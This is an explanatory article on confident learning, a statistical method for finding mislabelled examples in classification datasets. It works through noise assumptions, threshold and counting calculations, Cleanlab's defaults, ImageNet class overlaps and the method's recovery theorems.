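# Confident learning: estimating label errors from out-of-sample predicted probabilities

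## Wrong labels, predicted probabilities and the assumption about noise

Confident learning is a family of statistical methods for finding wrong labels in a dataset. A classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, usually learns from examples that people or other programs have already labelled, and some of those labels are wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, gave the approach its general form. Their procedure uses the dataset's existing labels and the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible label of an example it did not train on. It doesn't need verified labels or a second annotator.

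In a collection of 1,000 photographs of dogs and foxes, an annotator has labeled a photograph of a dog as a fox. The *given label* is the one recorded in the dataset, here fox. The *true label* is the one the example should have, here dog, and it is not available to the method. The owner of the collection wants to know how many labels are wrong, which class the annotators mistake for which, and which photographs to check. Checking every photograph by hand would answer these questions, but this is impractical for the many datasets with millions of examples.

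Northcutt and colleagues assume that every example has exactly one true label. But a photograph of a dog and a fox has two correct labels, and a blurred photograph may have none.

### A table of errors

Suppose somebody checked all thousand photographs and got the following results. The figures are invented, and each is a share of the whole collection.

| | True label: dog | True label: fox | Total |
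|---|---|---|---|
| Given label: dog | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Given label: fox | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

The four inner cells are the *joint distribution* of given and true labels, which is the share of examples with each pair of given label and true label. Correct labels lie on the diagonal, so the error rate is 1 minus the diagonal sum, 1 − 0.89 = 0.11, or 110 photographs. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used the same subtraction in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* to estimate how many labels to suspect in well-known test sets. The off-diagonal cells show the direction of the mistakes, with 90 dogs labeled as foxes and 20 foxes labeled as dogs.

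The totals are the *marginals* of the table. The right-hand column shows how common each given label is, so anyone can get it by counting the labels. The bottom row shows the real proportions of dogs and foxes, which are unknown until someone checks or estimates them.

Dividing each column by its total gives the *noise transition matrix*, the probability of each given label for each true class. A dog gets the label fox with probability 0.09/0.60 = 0.15, and a fox gets the label dog with probability 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. The reverse probability, that a photograph labelled fox is really of a dog, is 0.09/0.47, or about 19%. The 15% and the 19% are easy to mix up, and the gap between them grows when one class is much rarer than the other.

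The number of errors depends on the size of each class as well as on the transition matrix. Fifteen per cent of the dogs is 90 photographs only because there are 600 dogs. Confident learning therefore estimates the joint distribution, from which both the counts and the rates can be calculated. The joint distribution doesn't identify which photographs are mislabelled, so the method also has to compare labels with predictions one by one.

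### Errors that depend on the class, and errors that depend on the picture

If a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.8 for dog and the label is fox, the label may be wrong, or the model may be. MIT's *Lecture 2* (2024), from a course on data-centric AI, points out that nobody can tell these apart without some assumption about how label errors arise.

Confident learning assumes *class-conditional noise*: label errors whose probability depends only on the true class. With x standing for the example itself (here, the pixels of the photograph), the assumption reads

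p(given | true, x) = p(given | true).

Someone who already knows that the animal is a dog gets no further clue from the photograph about whether its label is wrong. The opposite case is *input-dependent noise*, often called instance-dependent noise, where the probability of an error also depends on features of the example.

Two annotators can produce exactly the table above and still differ in this respect. The first is careless and accidentally labels 15% of the dogs fox, whatever they look like. The second is careful but has never come across the Shiba Inu, a reddish breed with pricked ears. Suppose 100 of the 600 dogs are Shibas, and she labels 88 of them fox, along with 2 of the other 500 dogs. Both annotators have labeled 90 dogs fox, so the joint distribution and the transition matrix are the same for both.

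Suppose a separate model is trained on each annotator's labels and learns perfectly how those labels depend on the pictures. The model trained on the careless annotator's labels gives a Shiba a probability of 0.15 for fox, so a Shiba labelled fox stands out. The model trained on the careful annotator's labels gives the same Shiba a probability of 0.88 for fox, so her wrong labels agree with the predictions and the 12 Shibas she labelled correctly look like mistakes.

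In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt and colleagues defend the class-conditional assumption by noting that a leopard in the image collection ImageNet is more likely to be labelled jaguar than bathtub. The 2021 study of test sets gives a similar example with tigers, cheetahs and CD players, and MIT's lecture adds that annotators gave the label "pig" to many boars but to no missiles or keyboards. These are good arguments against *uniform* noise, a cruder model in which every wrong class is equally likely. They don't really bear on the equation above, which says that a leopard half hidden in grass is no more likely to get a wrong label than a leopard in plain view. In *LaplaceConfidence*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2023) call input-independent noise unrealistic because an unrecognizable image is more likely to get a wrong label. MIT's lecture leaves out input-dependent noise because modelling it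 takes many assumptions about the data. On this evidence, the class-conditional assumption looks more like a simplification that keeps the method workable than a finding about annotators.

### Predictions on examples the model has not seen

The *checking model* is the model whose predicted probabilities are used to judge the given labels. It usually has to learn from those same labels, mistakes included, because the owner has no others. A large enough model can memorize individual examples. If it trained on the mislabelled dog, it may have learnt to predict fox for that photograph so confidently that the error goes unnoticed. Chen and colleagues describe how deep networks usually fit general patterns first and memorize the noisy examples later. *Computing Out-of-Sample Predicted Probabilities with Cross-Validation*, from the documentation of Cleanlab, the open-source software for confident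 learning, therefore tells users never to supply predictions on the examples that trained the model.

The standard remedy is *k-fold cross-validation*. With k = 4, as in the experiments in *Confident Learning*, the owner splits the thousand photographs at random into four parts of 250. She trains a model on three parts and records its probabilities for the fourth. She repeats this with a new model each time until she has held out each part once. Every photograph then has an *out-of-sample predicted probability* for each class, meaning one from a model that did not train on that photograph. She could also use a model trained on a separate dataset, which would make the folds unnecessary.

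An example's *self-confidence* is the probability that the model assigns to its given label. If the dog labelled fox gets 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for fox, its self-confidence is 0.1. A low value is a reason to suspect the label.

Holding out a photograph removes only the influence of its own label. In the careful annotator's case, each round of training still includes about 66 of the 88 Shibas labelled fox, which is plenty for a model to learn from. Repeated human annotations of the same images can be used to measure how strongly real models pick up such patterns of mislabelling.

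The probabilities also have to be approximately correct. For example, about 80% of the photographs that get 0.8 for fox should carry the label fox. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call a classifier with such probabilities *well-calibrated*. They say that logistic regression tends to be well-calibrated, while naive Bayes classifiers, decision trees and support vector machines do not. Engineers can usually correct the outputs afterwards, for instance by fitting a logistic curve that turns raw scores into probabilities (Platt scaling). Neural networks tend to be overconfident, and more so for some classes than for others. A single cut-off would then be too strict for some classes and too lax for others, so confident learning sets a separate cut-off for each class.

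Calibration here is measured against the given labels, since the model was trained only on those. A model that gives Shibas a probability of 0.88 for fox on the careful annotator's labels is perfectly calibrated, because 88 out of 100 Shibas are labeled fox. Better calibration helps correct a model's inaccurate probabilities but doesn't address input-dependent noise.

### Judging the flags

The method flags labels it identifies as likely errors. *Precision* is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and *recall* is the share of all wrong labels that the method flags. Suppose it flags 100 of the thousand photographs, and 77 of those labels are wrong. Precision is then 77%. The collection has 110 wrong labels in total, so recall is 77/110, or 70%.

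Recall takes much more work to measure than precision. Measuring precision only requires reviewing the 100 flagged photographs. Measuring recall requires knowing about the 33 errors among the 900 unflagged photographs too, which means reviewing all or a random sample of those, or having planted the errors in the first place. A method can have high precision and still miss most of the errors.

Labels can also come from a *weak supervisor*, a less capable model whose labels are used to train a more capable one, the *strong student*. A weak supervisor that mistakes Shibas for foxes is likely to do so consistently, so its errors may resemble the careful annotator's more than the careless one's.

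### Forerunners

The noise assumption goes back to *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988). In *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, Kearns (1998) credits that paper with the first treatment of random label noise in learning theory. In Angluin and Laird's Classification Noise Process, a source draws an example and labels it positive or negative, with a fixed probability η (below one half) that the label is wrong. Later papers routinely cite this work for class-conditional noise, which allows each class its own flip rate, but the 1988 process is narrower because it has a single rate for both classes.

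What Angluin and Laird showed is that a learner can see through noise of this kind. Let d be the share of examples on which a candidate rule differs from the correct rule. The candidate disagrees with a reported label either when the rule is wrong and the report right, or when the rule is right and the report wrong, so its expected rate of disagreement is

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

Since η is below one half, this is smallest when d is zero. Given enough examples, the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels is close to the correct one, and its rate of disagreement is an estimate of η. There is thus a precedent from 1988 for estimating how many labels are wrong using only the noisy labels.

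The same paper gives a small counterexample in which the flip rate varies with the example. There are two kinds of example, a (10% of the data) and b (90%), and both are truly positive. The labeller mislabels 60% of a and 48% of b. The correct rule, "everything is positive", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 49.2% of the labels. The wrong rule, "only b is positive", disagrees with 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.48 = 47.2%. As with the Shibas, the wrong rule fits the labels better, and more data will not change that. This happens here even though fewer than half of all labels are wrong.

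Elkan and Noto studied a problem in which positives can be mislabelled as negatives, but not the reverse. A database listed over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes, but no database lists the proteins that are not involved. Treating all unlisted proteins as negatives mislabels the ones that the database has yet to include. Elkan and Noto assumed that every true positive has the same chance c of being labelled, whatever its features, which is the class-conditional assumption for one class. A model that learns to tell labelled from unlabelled examples then outputs c times the probability that an example is positive, so dividing its output by c gives that probability. They estimated c by averaging the model's predictions over labelled positives held out of training. In an artificial test with a true c of 0.2, the average over just 20 such examples was 0.1928. Confident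 learning later adopted this kind of average, a model's mean prediction for the examples that carry a label, as its cut-off for each class.

Northcutt, Wu and Chuang (2017), in *Learning with Confident Examples*, extended the idea to errors in both directions, with a separate flip rate for each of two classes. Their algorithm, rank pruning, counts an example as confidently positive if its prediction is at least the average for examples labelled positive, and as confidently negative if it is at most the average for examples labelled negative. It estimates the flip rate for positives as the share of confident positives that carry a negative label. If dog is the positive class in the table above, the noise is class-conditional and the model is ideal, every true dog gets a prediction of 0.85 and every true fox 0.05. These averages are about 0.82 and 0.20, so every dog counts as confidently positive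 and every fox as confidently negative, and the counts recover the flip rates of 0.15 and 0.05 exactly.

Counting is more robust than Elkan and Noto's averaging, because any error in a predicted probability shifts an average, but a count changes only when the error moves an example across a threshold. Rank pruning also estimates how many labels in each class are wrong and discards that many examples, starting with those whose predictions fit their labels worst. Northcutt and colleagues tested it on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with half of the ones mislabelled and half of the "one" labels attached to other digits. After pruning, they trained a network that distinguished ones from other digits with an error of 0.25%. The result is striking, though the algorithm assumes that labels flip at random within each class, which is the kind of label error it handles best.

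When there are only two classes, a mislabeled example must belong to the other one. The 2019 generalization had to add a step to work out which class a suspect example belongs to, because with a hundred classes there are ninety-nine alternatives.

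## How the method counts, ranks and removes errors

In 2019, Northcutt and colleagues added a table of counts called the *confident joint*. Each row is a given label, and each column is the class an example seems to belong to based on the model's predictions, so an image labelled fox that seems to be a dog goes in the fox row and the dog column. The procedure uses the given labels and out-of-sample predicted probabilities to compute a threshold for each class and fill in the table. It then converts the counts into an estimate of the joint distribution, uses that estimate to determine how many labels to remove, and ranks the examples to select which ones.

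The table uses ten invented examples so that readers can follow the calculation by hand. There are two classes, A and B, and each example's name starts with its given label. The last two columns show two guesses at the true label, which are the class with the highest probability and the class into which confident learning counts the example.

| Example | p(A) | p(B) | Most probable class | Counted as |
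|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | A | A |
| A2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | A | A |
| A3 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A | A |
| A4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | A | A |
| A5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | A | not counted |
| A6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A | B |
| B1 | 0.42 | 0.58 | B | B |
| B2 | 0.48 | 0.52 | B | B |
| B3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | A | B |
| B4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | A | A |

### Class thresholds

The *class threshold* is the average self-confidence of the examples that carry a given class label. If n(j) examples have the given label j, and p(j; x) is the predicted probability of class j for example x, then

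t(j) = Σ p(j; x) / n(j), summed over the examples with given label j.

For A this is (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.55)/6 = 0.825. For B it is (0.58 + 0.52 + 0.45 + 0.05)/4 = 0.40.

The examples labelled A mostly get high probabilities for A, while those labelled B get middling ones for B at best. This can happen when the model is overconfident about one class or when one class is much more common in the dataset. With a separate threshold for each class, 0.45 is fairly high for B and 0.70 is low for A.

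The thresholds come from the given labels, so wrong labels affect them. Without B4, the threshold for B would be about 0.52, and A6, whose probability for B is 0.45, would no longer count as a B. A single label has this much influence only because the class is tiny, but a large share of wrong labels would also lower the threshold of a large class.

Northcutt and colleagues mention using the 90th percentile instead of the average as the threshold, for someone who wants fewer and more certain flags, but they leave testing this to future work. In the example, it would raise the thresholds to 0.95 for A and about 0.56 for B (interpolating between neighbouring values). B4 would then be the only suspect label, but six of the ten examples would go uncounted, so the estimate would be based on the other four.

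### Filling in the confident joint

Writing C(i, j) for the cell in row i and column j, the rule is:

C(i, j) is the number of examples x with given label i for which p(j; x) ≥ t(j) and p(j; x) is the highest among the classes whose thresholds x reaches.

A1 to A4 reach the threshold for A and go into the A column. A6 falls short of 0.825 for A but reaches 0.40 for B, so it counts as a B labeled A. B1, B2 and B3 reach the threshold for B. B4 has a probability of 0.95 for A, so it counts as an A labeled B. A5 reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out.

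| | Counted as A | Counted as B | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Given label B | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The method deliberately leaves some examples out, because an image that belongs to none of the classes will often get low probabilities for all of them, and forcing it into the table would add noise. MIT's lecture uses an example with eight images and thresholds of 0.7 for cow, 0.7 for fox and 0.9 for dog. One image labelled dog has a probability of only 0.5 for dog and reaches no threshold, so the lecturers leave it out and mark it "out of distribution". The rule also excludes more ordinary examples, such as A5. Its probability is 0.70 for A and 0.30 for the other class, but the other examples labelled A score so high that 0.70 falls below the threshold for A.

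An example can also reach several thresholds at once, which Northcutt and colleagues call a *collision*. This can't happen with the ten examples, because each example's two probabilities add up to 1 and the two thresholds add up to more than 1. Collisions are more common when a model spreads its probabilities evenly over the classes, and never occur when it puts all the probability on one class.

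The method resolves a collision by choosing the class with the highest probability, but the paper gives two versions of this rule. In the formula, the choice is limited to classes whose thresholds the example has reached, while in the pseudocode it includes every class. Suppose three classes have thresholds of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.60, and an example's probabilities for them are 0.33, 0.22 and 0.45. The example reaches only the first two thresholds, so the formula assigns it to the first class, but the pseudocode assigns it to the third. The reference code in *count*, Cleanlab's documentation of its counting functions, follows the pseudocode.

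As in rank pruning, a small change in a probability usually doesn't change the counts. The scores don't have to be probabilities, and a network's raw outputs also work, according to MIT's lecture.

### From counts to the joint distribution

The confident joint covers nine of the ten examples, so its rows don't match the number of labels in each class. The owner knows those numbers exactly, since she can count six labels of A and four of B. The next step therefore rescales each row to its known total and divides by the number of examples n:

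Q(i, j) = (n(i) / n) × C(i, j) / (C(i, 1) + … + C(i, m)),

where m is the number of classes. No row can be empty, because the example with the highest self-confidence in a class always reaches that class's average and so lands somewhere in the row.

The A row becomes 4/5 × 6 = 4.8 and 1/5 × 6 = 1.2. The B row already adds up to 4, so it stays at 1 and 3. Dividing all four entries by 10 gives the estimated joint distribution.

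| | True label: A | True label: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given label: A | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Given label: B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |

The diagonal adds up to 0.78, so the estimated error rate is 22%. Based on the column totals, the estimated true shares are 58% A and 42% B, compared with 60% and 40% among the given labels. In the noise transition matrix, a true A gets the label B with probability 0.10/0.58, or about 17%, and a true B gets the label A with probability 0.12/0.42, or about 29%. Among the given labels, an estimated 20% of the A labels and 25% of the B labels are wrong.

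Rescaling assumes that the uncounted examples in a row are divided between the classes in the same way as the counted ones. The estimate therefore counts A5 as four-fifths of a correct label and one-fifth of an error, although the model's probabilities don't specifically support that split. The assumption is harder to defend for examples that belong to no class. In MIT's lecture, two images are labelled dog, but the table counts only one of them, as a dog. The lecturers had marked the other as out of distribution, but rescaling the row raises the count of correctly labelled dogs from one to two, so that image is counted as a correctly labelled dog.

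### Why simple disagreement gives a different answer

A simpler test flags every example whose most probable class differs from its given label. This test flags B3 and B4, whereas the confident joint flags A6 and B4.

A6 and B3 have identical predictions, 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The disagreement test uses the higher probability, so it assigns both to class A and flags the label of B3 as wrong. Confident learning compares each probability with the average for its class. Because 0.55 is far below the average for A and 0.45 is slightly above the average for B, it assigns both to class B and flags the label of A6 instead.

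We can't tell from the ten examples alone which pair is right. If the model generally scores A too high, perhaps because A is more common, the thresholds correct for that. But if A6 is just an unusual A, the threshold wrongly flagged it and the disagreement test correctly did not.

The choice of counting rule affects the estimated classes more than the estimated error rate. Counting by the most probable class puts all six examples labelled A in the A column and splits the four labelled B evenly between the two columns. The estimated error rate is then 20%, close to the other estimate of 22%. But all the estimated errors are now true A's labelled B, and the estimated true share of A is 80% instead of 58%.

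Northcutt and colleagues compare their method with a baseline that flags an example when its given label differs from the model's predicted label. INCV, an earlier method for training on noisy labels, repeats this test over several rounds of cross-validation, retraining the model each time.

### Choosing what to remove

*Confident Learning* compares five ways of selecting the labels to remove.

- **Disagreement** removes every example whose most probable class isn't its given label.
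- **Off-diagonal counts** remove the examples that the confident joint placed outside its diagonal.
- **Pruning by class** uses the estimated joint distribution to work out how many labels of each class are wrong, then removes that many examples from the class, starting with the lowest self-confidence.
- **Pruning by noise rate** does this for each pair of classes. For a given label i and a true label j, it removes n × Q(i, j) of the examples labelled i, starting with those for which p(j; x) exceeds p(i; x) by the most.
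- **The intersection** removes an example only if pruning by class and pruning by noise rate both select it.

On the ten examples, every method except disagreement selects A6 and B4. The estimate of 1.2 wrong labels in class A rounds to one, and A6 has the lowest self-confidence in that class. The methods differ on larger datasets. With ten copies of each example, the off-diagonal counts flag 20 labels, but the rescaled table gives an estimate of 22 errors, 12 of them in class A. Pruning by class must therefore remove 12 labels from class A, so it removes the ten copies of A6 and two copies of A5. Those two copies have a predicted probability of 0.70 for their given label, and the rescaling is the only reason to remove them.

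With two classes, pruning by class and pruning by noise rate rank the examples identically, since a low probability for one class is a high probability for the other. With more classes, they can disagree. Suppose the table estimates that exactly one example labeled A is mislabeled and that its true class is B, and there are two candidates. The first has a probability of 0.10 for A and 0.30 for each of B, C and D. The second has 0.20 for A, 0.75 for B and almost nothing for C and D. Pruning by class removes the first candidate because its probability for A is lower. Pruning by noise rate removes the second because its probability for B exceeds its probability for A by more. The two methods select different examples, so their intersection removes neither.

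Northcutt and colleagues use the off-diagonal counts by default, because their recovery theorems apply to that method and it did well in their experiments. They also compared all five methods on Amazon product reviews, using star ratings as labels and a logistic regression on the words as the model. Of a million training reviews, disagreement removed about 291,000, the off-diagonal counts 246,000, the intersection 250,000, and pruning by class and pruning by noise rate 257,000 each. After 50 passes over the data, models trained on the remaining reviews predicted held-out ratings with 90.0% to 90.2% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for a model trained on all the reviews.

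On this evidence, the choice between the five methods matters much less than whether to remove anything. But the gain of almost six percentage points is a poor guide to ordinary datasets. Northcutt and colleagues estimated that fewer than 4% of the labels in the full collection were wrong, which left little room for improvement. They therefore built the training set by combining about 244,000 reviews that their own methods had flagged with a random sample of the rest. The experiment shows that the flagged reviews were bad for training, but in a dataset that contains far more of them than usual.

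### Ranking the suspects

If a dataset's owner prefers to check suspicious labels by hand, the order matters. The simplest way to rank the labels is by self-confidence, lowest first. This gives the same order as sorting by cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of a classifier's error, from highest to lowest, because the loss on an example is the negative logarithm of its self-confidence. According to MIT's lecture, sorting alone gives no point at which to stop checking. The estimated number of errors can serve as the cutoff.

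The other common score is the *normalized margin*, which is the self-confidence minus the highest predicted probability of any other class:

margin(x) = p(i; x) − max p(j; x) over all j ≠ i, where i is the given label.

B4 scores 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90, B3 scores −0.10 and A6 scores +0.10. The margin distinguishes an example with high probability on one other class from an example whose probability is spread over several classes. In the four-class case above, the margin is −0.20 for the candidate whose probability is spread over B, C and D, and −0.55 for the one with most of its probability on B. Self-confidence ranks them in the opposite order. Northcutt and colleagues report that ordering the detected errors by normalized margin works well.

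Neither score uses the class thresholds. Both rank B3 ahead of A6, although the confident joint counts A6 as an error and B3 as correct. Cleanlab has an option to subtract the thresholds from the probabilities before scoring. A6 then gets 0.55 − 0.825 = −0.275 and B3 gets 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05, so A6 ranks ahead of B3.

A correctly labeled example can still rank high because the model is wrong. The 20 most suspicious Amazon reviews by normalized margin include a one-star review that reads "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b," for which the model predicted five stars. The model represents a review as an average of its words, so it can't detect sarcasm. Northcutt and colleagues consider the flagged reviews reasonable except for the sarcastic ones.

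### Training on the remaining examples

Confident learning removes suspect examples instead of relabeling them. Many other methods keep every example and adjust its influence on training according to estimated noise or the model's predictions. According to MIT's lecture, a drawback of those methods is that errors in the predicted probabilities affect each update of the model being trained. With removal, these errors affect only which examples are in the training set.

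Removal does change the balance between the classes. The rescaled table contains an estimated 5.8 true A's, of which 4.8 carry the label A. The remaining 1.0 carries the label B and disappears with the other errors. To compensate, Northcutt and colleagues multiply the training loss of each class i by

weight(i) = (estimated share of true class i) / Q(i, i).

This comes to 0.58/0.48 ≈ 1.21 for A and 0.42/0.30 = 1.40 for B. The 4.8 correctly labelled A's then count as 5.8, and the 3.0 correctly labelled B's count as 4.2. The weights also come from imperfect estimates, but there is only one per class and they stay fixed throughout training.

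### The cost

Building the confident joint for n examples and m classes takes time and memory proportional to m² + nm. The nm term comes from making one comparison for each example and class, and the m² term comes from the table. Northcutt and colleagues needed three minutes on an ordinary processor to find the suspect labels in ImageNet.

Obtaining the predictions takes much longer than finding the errors. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, cross-validation took an hour, finding the errors took less than a minute, and training the final model took another hour. INCV, which trains repeatedly, took up to 20 hours on the same machine. For WebVision, a set of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, Northcutt and colleagues skipped cross-validation by using a network trained on ImageNet, and had a list of suspected label errors after three minutes on a laptop.

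### Defaults in the cleanlab package

The open-source package, Cleanlab, doesn't follow the paper's default. According to its source code, its main function, *find_label_issues*, prunes by noise rate unless the user selects another filter. The developers left a comment in the code about possibly switching to the off-diagonal counts. Besides the paper's five methods, the package has two filters that select the examples with the lowest self-confidence or the lowest normalized margin in the whole dataset.

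More importantly, the function adds a final step that the paper doesn't include. With all filters except the two based on lowest scores, it removes the flag from any example whose most probable class is its given label. In the worked example, pruning by noise rate selects A6 and B4, but the final step clears A6 because A is still its more probable class. These filters therefore flag only labels that the disagreement test would also flag, though the thresholds can exclude some of them.

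The function that estimates the number of errors makes the same correction by default and would return one error for the ten examples. An alternative setting that uses the rescaled table would return two. Cleanlab warns that the default can be too low when there are few classes and suggests the rescaled count for datasets with fewer than four. In Cleanlab's code, rescaling also rounds the table to whole examples while keeping the row totals. The 4.8 and 1.2 in the A row become 5 and 1, so the package would estimate an error rate of 20% instead of 22%. This rounding hardly matters in a dataset of realistic size.

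If the user supplies no predictions, the package's counting functions can compute them with logistic regression and five-fold cross-validation. They combine the predictions from all five folds before setting the thresholds. Separate thresholds for each fold would account for differences between the five models, but as Cleanlab points out, each fold's table would then be based on only 20 examples in a dataset of 100.

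By default, *find_label_issues* returns a true-or-false mark for each example, in the original order. To get a ranked list, users have to choose a score, either self-confidence, normalized margin or a measure based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. The function also leaves at least one example in each class so that rare classes don't disappear.

### Overlapping classes in the ImageNet training set

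The confident joint can reveal problems with the classes themselves. ImageNet's 2012 training set has 1,000 classes and gives each image one label, which makes sense only if no image belongs to two classes. Northcutt and colleagues applied the method to this set and listed the ten largest off-diagonal cells. The last column gives the number of images that simple disagreement puts in the same cell.

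| Given label | Counted as | Confident joint | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| projectile | missile | 645 | 494 |
| tub | bathtub | 539 | 400 |
| breastplate | cuirass | 476 | 398 |
| green lizard | chameleon | 437 | 369 |
| chameleon | green lizard | 435 | 362 |
| missile | projectile | 433 | 362 |
| maillot | maillot | 417 | 338 |
| horned viper | sidewinder | 416 | 336 |
| corn | ear | 410 | 333 |
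| keyboard | space bar | 407 | 293 |

One row pairs maillot with maillot because ImageNet contains two classes with this name, a word for a swimsuit. The second is an accidental duplicate that other researchers had already reported. Annotators could not have told the two apart by name, so merging the classes makes more sense than correcting the 417 labels one at a time.

Most of the other pairs also appear to be badly separated classes. A bathtub is a kind of tub, an ear can be an ear of corn, and a photograph of a keyboard normally includes the space bar. Northcutt and colleagues describe the 645 images in the largest cell as missiles mislabelled as projectiles, their parent class. But a missile is a projectile, so the label is imprecise but not exactly false. The method also counts 433 images labelled missile as projectiles. For chameleons and green lizards, the counts in the two directions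 are almost equal, at 435 and 437, as expected if the boundary between the classes is unclear.

The confident joint counts more images than the disagreement method in every row, for the same reason that it flagged A6. At least 151 of the 645 images it counted as missiles (645 − 494) had a different most probable class, and it included them only because of the thresholds. Both methods still rank the problem classes in much the same order, so either could help find overlapping classes.

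Northcutt and colleagues checked a random sample of 500 images that pruning by noise rate had flagged. In 58% of them they found a wrong label, several objects that deserved labels of their own, or a problem with the classes. The other 42% were false alarms. They don't break down the 58%, but it includes images with several correct labels, so the precision for wrong labels alone must be lower. They didn't check unflagged images, so the recall is unknown.

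They also trained new networks after removing increasing portions of the flagged images, up to all of them, and compared the results with those from removing the same number of images at random. Removing flagged images gave better accuracy in nearly every comparison. Even with about 10% of the training set gone, accuracy was moderately higher than with all the images, and the improvement was largest for the duplicated maillot class. The main graphs show whichever removal method did best at each point, so they show a somewhat larger gain than a user who has to choose one method in advance should expect. The images used to measure accuracy kept their original labels, including any wrong ones.

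## When the assumption holds: the recovery theorems and errors planted in CIFAR-10

Nobody knows the true labels of ImageNet, so checking 500 flagged images could not measure recall. It also didn't show whether the false alarms came from a weak model or from label errors that break the class-conditional assumption. Northcutt and colleagues therefore studied the method where the assumption holds. They proved that it finds every label error if the model's predictions are good enough. They also changed labels at random in CIFAR-10, so they knew which ones were wrong.

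### The ideal condition

The proof starts with predictions that contain no error at all. Northcutt and colleagues call a model's predictions *ideal* if, for every example x with true class j and every label i,

p(i; x) = p(given = i | true = j).

The right-hand side is an entry of the noise transition matrix. In the collection of dogs and foxes, an ideal model therefore gives every dog a probability of 0.85 for dog and 0.15 for fox, and every fox 0.05 for dog and 0.95 for fox. No probability is 1 because the model predicts the annotator's label, not the animal. All dogs get the same two probabilities, however blurred the photograph.

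The class thresholds then follow from the noise rates. Some of the examples labelled i belong to other classes, and each member of class j contributes p(given = i | true = j) to their average probability of i, so

t(i) = Σ p(given = i | true = j) × p(true = j | given = i), summed over all classes j.

Of the photographs labelled dog, 96.2% show dogs and 3.8% show foxes. The threshold for dog is therefore 0.85 × 0.962 + 0.05 × 0.038 = 0.820, and the same calculation gives 0.797 for fox. The confident joint then recovers the table of errors exactly, as rank pruning did.

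### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 extends this result to any number of classes. It requires ideal predictions and a noise transition matrix in which each diagonal entry is the largest in its row and in its column. The confident joint then puts every example into the cell for its given label and its true label. The method finds every label error without a false alarm, and the estimated joint distribution equals the true one, apart from rounding. (In a class of five examples, an error rate of 39% can only appear as two errors, or 40%.)

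The columns of the matrix are true classes and the rows are given labels. The column condition means that members of a class get the right label more often than any particular wrong one. The row condition means that a label is more common among members of its own class than among members of any other class.

The proof first shows that every example reaches the threshold of its true class. By the formula above, t(i) is a weighted average of the entries in row i, so it can't exceed the largest entry. Under the row condition, that entry is p(given = i | true = i), which is also the ideal probability of i for every member of class i. All members of the class therefore reach t(i).

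An example may also reach the threshold of another class as well as its own. This is a collision, and the method chooses the class with the highest probability, which the column condition guarantees is the true class. Every example therefore lands in the right column, and its known given label determines the row. Because every example is counted, rescaling the rows does not change the counts.

### Why the diagonal must be largest in both directions

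Collisions can occur even with ideal predictions. Suppose three classes make up 5%, 5% and 90% of a collection and the labels have the following noise transition matrix. The last column gives the thresholds from the formula.

| | True class 1 | True class 2 | True class 3 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given label 1 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.371 |
| Given label 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.202 |
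| Given label 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.795 |

Only 10% of class 3 gets the label 1, but class 3 is so large that it supplies more than half of the examples with that label. These class 3 examples have a probability of 0.10 for class 1, which lowers the class 1 threshold to 0.371. Members of class 2 pass that threshold because their probability for class 1 is 0.40. They also pass the threshold for class 2, with a probability of 0.55. Confident learning chooses the class with the larger probability, so it correctly assigns them to class 2.

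Now suppose annotators label 50% of class 2 as 1 and only 45% as 2. The diagonal entry for class 2 is still the largest in its row but no longer the largest in its column. Members of class 2 again reach both thresholds, but their predicted probability is now higher for class 1, so the method assigns them all to class 1. It treats their wrong labels of 1 as correct and flags their correct labels of 2 as errors.

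A matrix that breaks only the row condition causes a different failure. In one example, class 2 makes up 90% of the collection, and classes 1 and 3 make up 5% each. Class 1 is labelled 1 40% of the time, and labelled 2 or 3 30% of the time each. Class 2 is labelled 1 45% of the time and 2 the other 55%, while class 3 is always labelled correctly. Each class still gets its own label most often. But nearly all examples labelled 1 belong to class 2, whose members have a probability of 0.45 for that label, so the threshold for class 1 is about 0.448. Members of class 1 have a probability of only 0.40 for label 1, which is below the threshold. They also miss the other two thresholds, so the table counts none of them.

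Northcutt and colleagues point out that simple disagreement also finds every error under the conditions of Theorem 1. It needs only the column condition, because the most probable class is then always the true one. The theorem therefore gives no reason to use thresholds, and the case for them depends on what happens when predictions are wrong.

### Errors shared by a whole class

A network may be overconfident about one class and too cautious about another. Northcutt and colleagues model this by giving each class j its own multiplier a(j) and offset b(j):

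predicted p(j; x) = a(j) × ideal p(j; x) + b(j).

The threshold is an average of the same distorted numbers, so it becomes a(j) × t(j) + b(j). The same examples reach it as before, so the counts stay exact. The paper allows the multiplier a(j) to be any real number, but the argument works only if it is positive, because a negative multiplier would reverse every comparison.

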